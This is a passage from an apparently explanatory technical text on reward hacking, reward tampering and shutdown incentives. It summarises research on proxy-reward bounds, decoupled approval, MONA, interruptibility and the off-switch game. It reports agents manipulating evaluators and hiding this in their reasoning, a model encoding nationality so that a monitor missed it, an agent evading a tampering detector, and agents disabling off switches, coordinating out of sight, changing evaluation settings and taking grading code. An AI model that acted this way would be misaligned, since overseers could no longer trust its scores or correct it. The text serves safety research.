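In the parcel robot example, whether the designer's reward counts as a proxy depends on the base policy. If the penalty for breaking a vase is 30 points, the short route is worth 10 under the designer's reward and 4 under the true reward, while the long route is worth 6 under both. A base policy that only mixes these two routes gives a correlation of −1, so the designer's reward is not a proxy. Suppose instead that the base policy takes the short route 30% of the time, takes the long route 60% of the time, and fails to deliver in the other 10%, earning 0 under both rewards. The correlation is then about 0.37, because delivery earns more than failure under both rewards, so the designer's reward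 is a proxy. By this definition, a robot that always takes the short route has hacked it, because the robot's true return is 4, below the base policy's 4.8.

### A bound on the damage

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true return of any policy, given its proxy return and how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy. They measure the distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1:

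χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1, summed over all states and actions.

This divergence is zero if the two occupancy measures are the same, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. For example, if the base policy spends 1% of its time in a certain state and nothing else changes, raising that share to 11% gives a divergence of about 1, and raising it to 21% gives about 4.

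Scale the returns in the same way, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The bound is then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

This holds because the proxy can be split into two parts. In standard units, it equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √χ². The remainder therefore contributes at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain. The rest must come from the true reward, and dividing it by r gives the true gain.

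Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. Then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. At a divergence of 1, the bound is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so the true return has risen by at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true return may have fallen by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the divergence is below 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

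This suggests training the agent to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the more closely the agent has to keep to the base policy.

The designer can calculate every term in the bound from the proxy except r, which requires some information about the true reward, such as human ratings of the base policy's behaviour. The bound also assumes that the new policy never visits a state or takes an action that the base policy never does. If no policy has a positive bound, the method can still avoid reward hacking by keeping the base policy, but it cannot guarantee an improvement.

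### Restraining visited states instead of actions

Developers of language models already use a similar restraint. When they train a model on a reward learned from human preferences, they usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its action probabilities, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses words, and those of the original model. Restraining actions is equivalent to restraining occupancies for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not in longer tasks.

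Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. The agent doses insulin, the true reward reflects the patient's health, and the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step has nearly the same action probabilities, but the small reductions add up and the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this because the base policy seldom leads to such states. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like the one above.

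The χ² divergence also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily than KL does. For a state that the new policy visits 1,000 times as often as the base policy, KL adds about 7 per visit (the natural logarithm of the ratio), while χ² adds 999.

Neither penalty on occupancies can be computed directly for a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and convert its output into an estimate of the ratio between the two occupancies. Their algorithm, ORPO, alternates between updating this network and updating the policy.

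They tested it in five environments: traffic, insulin, a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, the tomato garden from the gridworld suite, and a language model. For the language model, a large learned reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, with χ² penalties.

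| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |
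| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy reward in all five environments. It beat the base policy in every environment when the penalty was on occupancies, but the penalty on actions failed in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but it closed only 11% in the pandemic task.

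These results also use the best penalty weight for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true return. A designer without access to the true reward would have to rely on the formula for λ, which requires an estimate of r.

### Planning for the worst proxy error

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the true reward as an opponent's choice. Among all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, the opponent picks the one that is worst for the agent's current policy. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case. The opponent's choice has an exact solution, which leads to a new bound:

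true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8 at a divergence of 1, compared with 0.5 under the older bound. At a divergence of 4, the two bounds are nearly the same, at −0.24 and −0.25. Both reach zero at a divergence of about 2.8. The new bound therefore guarantees a larger improvement where the older one already guarantees some, but it does not certify any additional policies as better than the base.

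In tests on the same five kinds of environment, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. The first result was expected, since the new method trains for the worst case. A more independent test used 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had the highest average return and the smallest spread over a wide range of those levels.

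Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, ORPO's second network had too little training to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. As a result, the agent still visited states that the base policy never reached, where neither bound applies. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits.

If the designer knows which features the true reward depends on but not their weights, a variant of the method restricts the opponent to rewards that are weighted sums of those features. The opponent's weights then show which features the policy is most exposed to. This variant did worse when the true reward included a feature the designer had left out. Both versions need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to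 0.9 for insulin.

### Repairing the proxy with feedback

A designer can also collect more information and correct the proxy reward. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, on the assumption that the proxy leads to near-optimal behaviour in the setting it was written for.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption and ask people to compare behaviours. Their method trains an agent on the current proxy, then shows a person the agent's runs alongside those of a reference policy. A network learns a correction g(s, a, s′) from the person's preferences, and the method adds this correction to the original proxy. The method then trains a new agent on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

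Preferences alone do not determine the correction. If the proxy ranks a bad run above a good one, the network could fix this by raising the good run's reward or lowering the bad run's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering the bad run's reward, because many known cases of reward hacking come from a proxy that gives too much reward for something. A second penalty keeps the correction near zero on runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both penalties shrink over time so the method can still correct other kinds of error in the proxy.

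They tested this on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments, with preferences that a program generated from the true reward. After two corrections, the repaired reward led to better policies than every alternative in three of the environments, and in traffic it tied with learning a reward from scratch. Its policies beat the reference policy in all four. It still matched or beat the alternatives with a randomly initialised reference policy, which would be useless as a restraint.

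Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once a correction no longer changes the agent's policy, that policy has at least as high a true return as the reference policy. The proof assumes that a person compares every pair of possible runs without error, judging each run by how far it falls short of optimal behaviour, and that the agent finds the best policy for each corrected reward. Under these conditions, the repaired reward passes both tests for hacking, but it passes the test by Skalse and colleagues only for a set of two policies, the agent's own and the reference. Further training could still take the agent to a policy outside that set. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually lowered the true return.

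### When a capable agent ends in catastrophe

These results don't show how bad the outcome could get if a very capable agent pursued a flawed proxy without restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which the outcome is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent picks a policy and the environment produces an outcome, such as a complete record of everything that happens afterwards. The model leaves out individual steps. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, and they call such objectives consequentialist. The designer fixes a proxy reward without knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

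Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is unimpressive but harmless. For example, a humanoid robot that runs on an untrained network falls over and stays there. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might change the world beyond recognition. They assume that the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two.

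The theorem says that an agent can reach the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

(1/a) · [V · log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The number a is the attainability, the chance that a capable agent which aims for one particular outcome can bring it about, taken for the most attainable outcome.

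A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, 1 in 100 is safe, and the agent can reach 1 in 1,000. The proxy is a ranked list of outcomes, and the agent goes down the list until it comes to one it can reach, which takes about 1,000 entries on average. The designer does not know in advance which entry that will be, so for the outcome to be safe half the time, about half of the first thousand or so entries have to be safe, compared with 1 in 100 in a random list. Raising the safe share from b = 0.01 to V = 0.5 takes 2.3 bits per entry, or about 2,300 bits in all.

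If the agent could reach only one outcome in a billion, the same calculation would give 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is large but feasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. But for the second factor in the formula to reach a terabyte, b would have to be around 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion, and the theorem does not show that b is that small in practice.

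In their example of a catastrophe, a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but the theorem concerns how many other tricks remain.

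### Less capability and fewer assumptions

A second theorem concerns an agent that maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, so a small λ keeps it close to harmless behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value, provided only that some of the uninformed policies may turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law, because too much capability leads to catastrophe and the right amount is useful. The theorem does not show how to find the proxy or the right λ, or how large the improvement will be.

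The large information requirement depends most on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one future is good then reveals nothing about a nearly identical one, so feedback doesn't generalise. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members share a value, with values independent between groups. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole group instead of a single outcome. They argue that this barely reduces the requirement if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt" is attainable half the time, the first factor in the formula drops to 2. The theorem assumes how well a reward generalises across outcomes, which is an empirical question.

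The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what an agent can achieve, and that the proxy cannot refer to the environment. It therefore does not cover side-effect penalties measured from an inaction baseline, because that baseline is what would have happened in the environment if the agent had done nothing. It also does not cover a reward that the designer keeps updating while the agent acts, which Marklund and colleagues regard as a promising way to avoid the problem. Finally, the theorem concerns an agent that explicitly maximises its proxy. Most deployed systems run with fixed parameters after training, and it is an open question when such a system behaves like a maximiser.

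### A scale for bad outcomes

In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revised how they measure catastrophe. An early version of their March paper had used a reference value based on an agent with an unrelated goal, which they describe as problematic in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Whether such an agent would do terrible damage depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious, and a definition should not have to assume them.

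The new definition uses a baseline value, which is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. To make this precise, they take the probability distribution over sequences with the shortest computer program, provided that it is independent of the true reward. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

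true return ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In the example, the state is a position on a 48 by 48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot. People have already moved the state close to the good spot and keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because an unrelated sequence is as likely to be near the bad spot as near the good one. An agent with a return of 3.9 or less therefore leaves people with at most half the value they would have had without it.

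A grid has no real catastrophes, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss the video game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks. Filling the world with random blocks takes a program of about 12 symbols, and so does emptying it. Either would destroy a city that took years to build, but a malicious agent could do much worse, such as building the city the designer would hate most. This argument is informal, and in a contrived programming language the ideal city could have the shortest program.

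Unlike the earlier tests, this scale separates useful agents from those that ruin everything. Two rewards can be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues even if the trained agent does a lot of good. In the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, the base policy can be anything, so a useful agent counts as hacking if it falls short of an excellent base policy. Their definition also does not distinguish an agent just below the base policy from one that ruins everything. Marklund and colleagues have not yet restated the March theorem in terms of the new definition.

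## Agents that can alter their reward signal or their off switch

The test for hackability compares two reward functions that stay fixed while the agent acts. In a real machine, the reward comes from sensors, programs and people, and the agent may be able to interfere with all of them. A robot rewarded for a tidy camera image can cover the lens, and a robot whose stop button is on the wall can block the button with a cupboard. Reward tampering is reward hacking by changing the process that produces the reward signal, and the bucket in the tomato garden is a small example.

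To study such behaviour, researchers drop the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. They make the reward process or the stop button part of the state, so that the agent's actions can change it.

### Rewards that the agent cannot trust

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one function to the MDP. In their corrupt reward MDP, each state s has a true reward R\*(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

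R̂(s) = Cₛ(R\*(s)).

Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The function C maps the true reward to the reward the robot observes. It returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and leaves the reward unchanged in every other room. Ordinary noise would average out over many visits, but this error would not, because the robot observes a reward of 1 every time it stands in the shower.

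If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent is guaranteed to do well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and these readings could be either both right or both reversed. The robot observes the same rewards either way, so it spends the same share x of its time in the shower. Its true reward per step is x if the readings are right and 1 − x if they are reversed, while a robot that knew the truth would earn 1. In at least one of the two cases, the robot loses ½ or more per step. The worst possible policy loses 1 per step, so no policy can cut the worst-case loss by more than half. Everitt and colleagues prove this "no free lunch" theorem in general by pairing each environment with a mirror image that has reversed true rewards and identical observations.

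An agent can still do badly when it knows that only a few states are corrupt. Suppose ten states have true rewards between 0.1 and 1, and at most two are corrupt. An agent visits them all, treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, and settles in the state that seems best. That state may be corrupt and worth only 0.1, while the state that looked worst is really worth 1. The agent then earns 0.9 less per step than it could for as long as it runs.

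A partial remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best. Suppose 20 of 100 states have a true reward of at least 0.8, and at most 4 states are corrupt. If the agent picks at random among the states that look worth 0.8 or more, at least 20 out of every 24 really are, so its average true reward is at least 0.67. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get almost no true reward. The method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

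### Several views of the same reward

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If its reward sensor gives a false reading in the shower, the agent gets no evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled reinforcement learning for methods that let the agent learn about one state while it is in another, for example by watching a person's choices or receiving a careful human evaluation of a situation it is not in.

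Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

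With decoupled feedback, the two reports agree. They could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out.

Suppose at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, observations from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and the agent can take the majority value.

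In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected all the reports. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps to get from any state to any other, the bound on the expected time is about 21 billion steps. The proof shows that learning is possible, but it doesn't show that moving at random is a practical way to learn.

The vote also fails if the errors have a common cause. A supervisor who wrongly believes the robot belongs in the shower will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks. The theorem therefore applies better to faulty sensors than to mistaken supervisors.

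### A diagram of the incentive to tamper

A causal influence diagram shows decisions, events and rewards as points, with arrows for direct influence. An agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward it maximises. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw such diagrams for an MDP in which the reward function has a setting Θ that the agent can change. Two chains lead from the first action, A₁, to the next reward, R₂:

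- A₁ → S₂ → R₂: the action changes the state, which earns reward.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂: the action changes the setting, which decides how much reward a state earns.

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the state. Changing the setting Θ₂ benefits the agent only if Θ₂ determines its reward R₂, so the link Θ₂ → R₂ creates the incentive to tamper.

In one example, a gridworld agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward settings mistakenly reward rocks. The settings change to the intended values if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the settings between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

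The designer can remove the link Θ₂ → R₂ by having the agent score all future states with its current settings, Θ₁. The agent cannot change these, because they were fixed before it acted. This design is called current-reward-function optimisation.

The agent may still have an incentive to influence its settings, because the settings at the next step also determine what it will do then. This gives the chain A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. An agent that foresees this will protect its current settings, even if they are wrong. The designer can remove the link Θ₂ → A₂ from the agent's planning by having it plan as if its settings will never change.

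| Design | Link removed | Behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | None | Changes the settings and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Scores with current settings, foresees changes | Θ₂ → R₂ | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores with current settings, ignores future changes | Θ₂ → R₂ and Θ₂ → A₂ | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores future changes to its settings has no reason to resist a correction, but it also has no reason to seek one or to protect its settings from accidents. Its indifference to correction is guaranteed only if the settings have no other effect on the world. If other people or machines can read them, the agent may gain by changing them to appear more cooperative.

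Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. In the example, this agent goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. It needs a correct model of how corrections relate to what the user wants. With a wrong model, it may dismiss a valid correction. It also has an incentive to gather information, and could in principle interrogate the user by force to get it.

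None of these designs prevents the agent from feeding misleading observations to an intact reward function, as it does by wearing the bucket in the tomato garden. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes computing the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that knows it is wearing a bucket would then get no extra reward for doing so, provided that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

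### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupling can also work within a single state. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train an agent on a supervisor's approval of its actions. The approval accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise immediate approval (γ = 0).

Normally the supervisor judges the action the agent has just taken, so an action that tampers with the feedback receives the inflated score. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and uses the answer to update its policy only on the action it asked about.

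Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. Under the normal method, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, each answer has a 50% chance of arriving just after the agent has tampered, which adds 5 on average. Answers about working then average 6, and answers about tampering average 5. This preserves the true difference of 1, so the agent learns to work.

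The proof assumes that tampering shifts all answers by the same amount. If the agent could change only the answers to questions about tampering, the method would fail.

Uesato and colleagues tested it in a three-dimensional simulation where the agent's task is to collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving a block. The table shows the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return.

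| Agent | Tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient reached the same rate. One-step approval without decoupling produced most of the fall from 78%. Agents trained that way still tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples, but they did not go looking for one.

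The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against the detector tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these tests was a neural network that had learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. A person who judges actions less accurately than this network would give the agent less useful approval, even without tampering.

### Optimising one step at a time

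*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies one-step optimisation to language models. At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so the agent's planning has to come from what the overseer expects to work.

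MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. In a causal influence diagram, a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it gains nothing by preparing a later hack. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, an incentive that decoupled approval is designed to remove.

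In one test, the agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid and receives 1 point for each. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two. Apart from a small penalty per step, the agent then gets an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds a pilot experiment in which simple classifiers learn to supply the approval.

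| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The pilot provides little evidence about safety. Its runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and the agent usually failed to get even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat by getting two in.

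Another test used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model received +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 for making the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect. The model trained with MONA averaged roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

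For this result to hold, approval has to come from a prediction of what will help rather than from what happened. In a variant, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the outcome of its decision as approval. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that steered the copy towards the rewarded decision now earned more approval.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. Agents trained with it also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and repairing the reward was enough.

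### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

A person who stops a robot also changes what it learns. Suppose the parcel robot can deliver through the garden for a reward of 10 or along the corridor for 6. While a painter is working in the garden, someone turns the robot back at the gate on half of its trips, for which it earns nothing. The designer does not want the robot to learn that the garden is a bad route or that it should avoid the person at the gate.

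*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a moment when someone else chooses the agent's action. It calls an agent safely interruptible if the agent eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

Q-learning, the method behind Rainbow, is off-policy, so it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows. It values the gate by the best action available there. Going on is worth 10, so the garden route is worth 10 however often someone turns the robot back. Sarsa is on-policy and learns from the actions the robot actually takes. It values the garden route at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the robot switches to the corridor. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa to update its estimate with the action the robot's own policy would have chosen at the gate, which restores the garden route's value to 10.

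In the 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds tests, A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable its off switch, while Rainbow, which is off-policy, did not. Being off-policy also made Rainbow fail the whisky test, in which drinking whisky makes the agent's actions more random. A designer has to decide which disturbances the agent should learn from and which it should ignore.

The designer chooses how to represent the interruption in the model. If it is represented as a gate that is locked half the time, it is part of the transition probabilities, and Q-learning also values the garden route at 5 and avoids it. The robot still has to get through the gate often enough to learn what lies beyond it.

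### When a robot should let a person decide

Safe interruptibility makes an agent indifferent to its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a positive reason to leave the switch working. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the human values that action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch.

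Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who knows the action's value and decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the human stops it exactly when the action would be harmful.

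Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is better than acting at once only while e is below 0.4.

The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. In general, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better than acting when e < 1 − p.

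| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Human error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes the human can make before the robot prefers to act alone. A robot that is certain the action is good never gains by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves for a more general model that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice for any belief the robot may hold and any pattern of human error.

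The robot may also be overconfident. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.99 when the real probability is 0.6, it will bypass a human who errs 5% of the time, although waiting for the human would be worth 5.5 and acting only 2. The robot's uncertainty therefore protects people only if it is realistic.

A robot that never blocks its off switch may still behave badly, for example by switching itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, and that it work effectively the rest of the time. In the off-switch game, a robot with p = 0.4 and a human who errs half the time expects −2 from acting and −1 from waiting, so it switches itself off. In another version of the game, the robot has information that the human lacks, and it can have a reason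 to bypass even a rational human.

### Why most rewards favour staying on

The off-switch game concerns a single action. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) examines what optimal policies do across many possible reward functions. Suppose switching off leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the switched-off state has the highest reward a quarter of the time. For the other three quarters of reward functions, an agent that maximizes only the reward of its final state should stay on.

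The theorems extend this counting argument to MDPs with suitable symmetries, where most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation. However, an action that leads to a state with more power, measured as average attainable value, is not always more likely to be optimal. The paper gives an example where such an action is less likely to be optimal than the alternative, because seeking power can be a detour.

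The main objection to these results is that trained agents need not be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) partly addresses this by extending the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. But the extended results still count parameter settings, and training does not pick rewards or settings at random. The fact that most possible agents avoid shutdown therefore does not give the probability that a particular trained agent will.

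### Evidence from language-model agents

Tampering is now a practical concern for language models that write and run code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats tampering as a separate category, which includes interference with tests, logs and tools.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (September 2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four open-weight models to solve coding tasks. The reward came mainly from an automated evaluator whose weaknesses the models had learned about from their instructions or from earlier training documents. All four learned to manipulate the evaluator. Instructions not to do so delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

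Hu and colleagues identified the manipulation by running the same programs through a stricter evaluator that the known tricks could not affect. This evaluator plays the same role as a safe state in the theorem on corrupt rewards. The models' written reasoning was less reliable evidence, because it hid or disguised the manipulation in about 30% of cases for two of the models and nearly all cases for the other two.

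The behaviour also spread to models that had not been through this training. After seeing ten programs from one of the manipulating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 manipulated the evaluator in 85% of its own submissions. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and below 1% for GPT-5.5. The formal models describe a single agent, so they do not represent one agent copying a strategy from another.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. According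 to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's research computers.

Changing the evaluation settings matches the chain A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Reading a reward function leaves it unchanged, so an attempt to find out how the scoring works does not match this chain. Such an attempt fits the incentive to gather information, which arises when an agent is unsure what will earn reward and can use the answer to choose its next actions. Removing the link Θ₂ → R₂ would not remove that incentive.

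The diagrams also assume that the agent is maximising a reward in the situation they describe. An evaluation usually measures a model without training it further. If these agents were not being trained during the evaluation, no reward depended on their scores, and their interest in the scoring must have carried over from earlier training. A diagram of the evaluation alone would then have shown no incentive to tamper.

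## When the agent or its overseer cannot see the whole state

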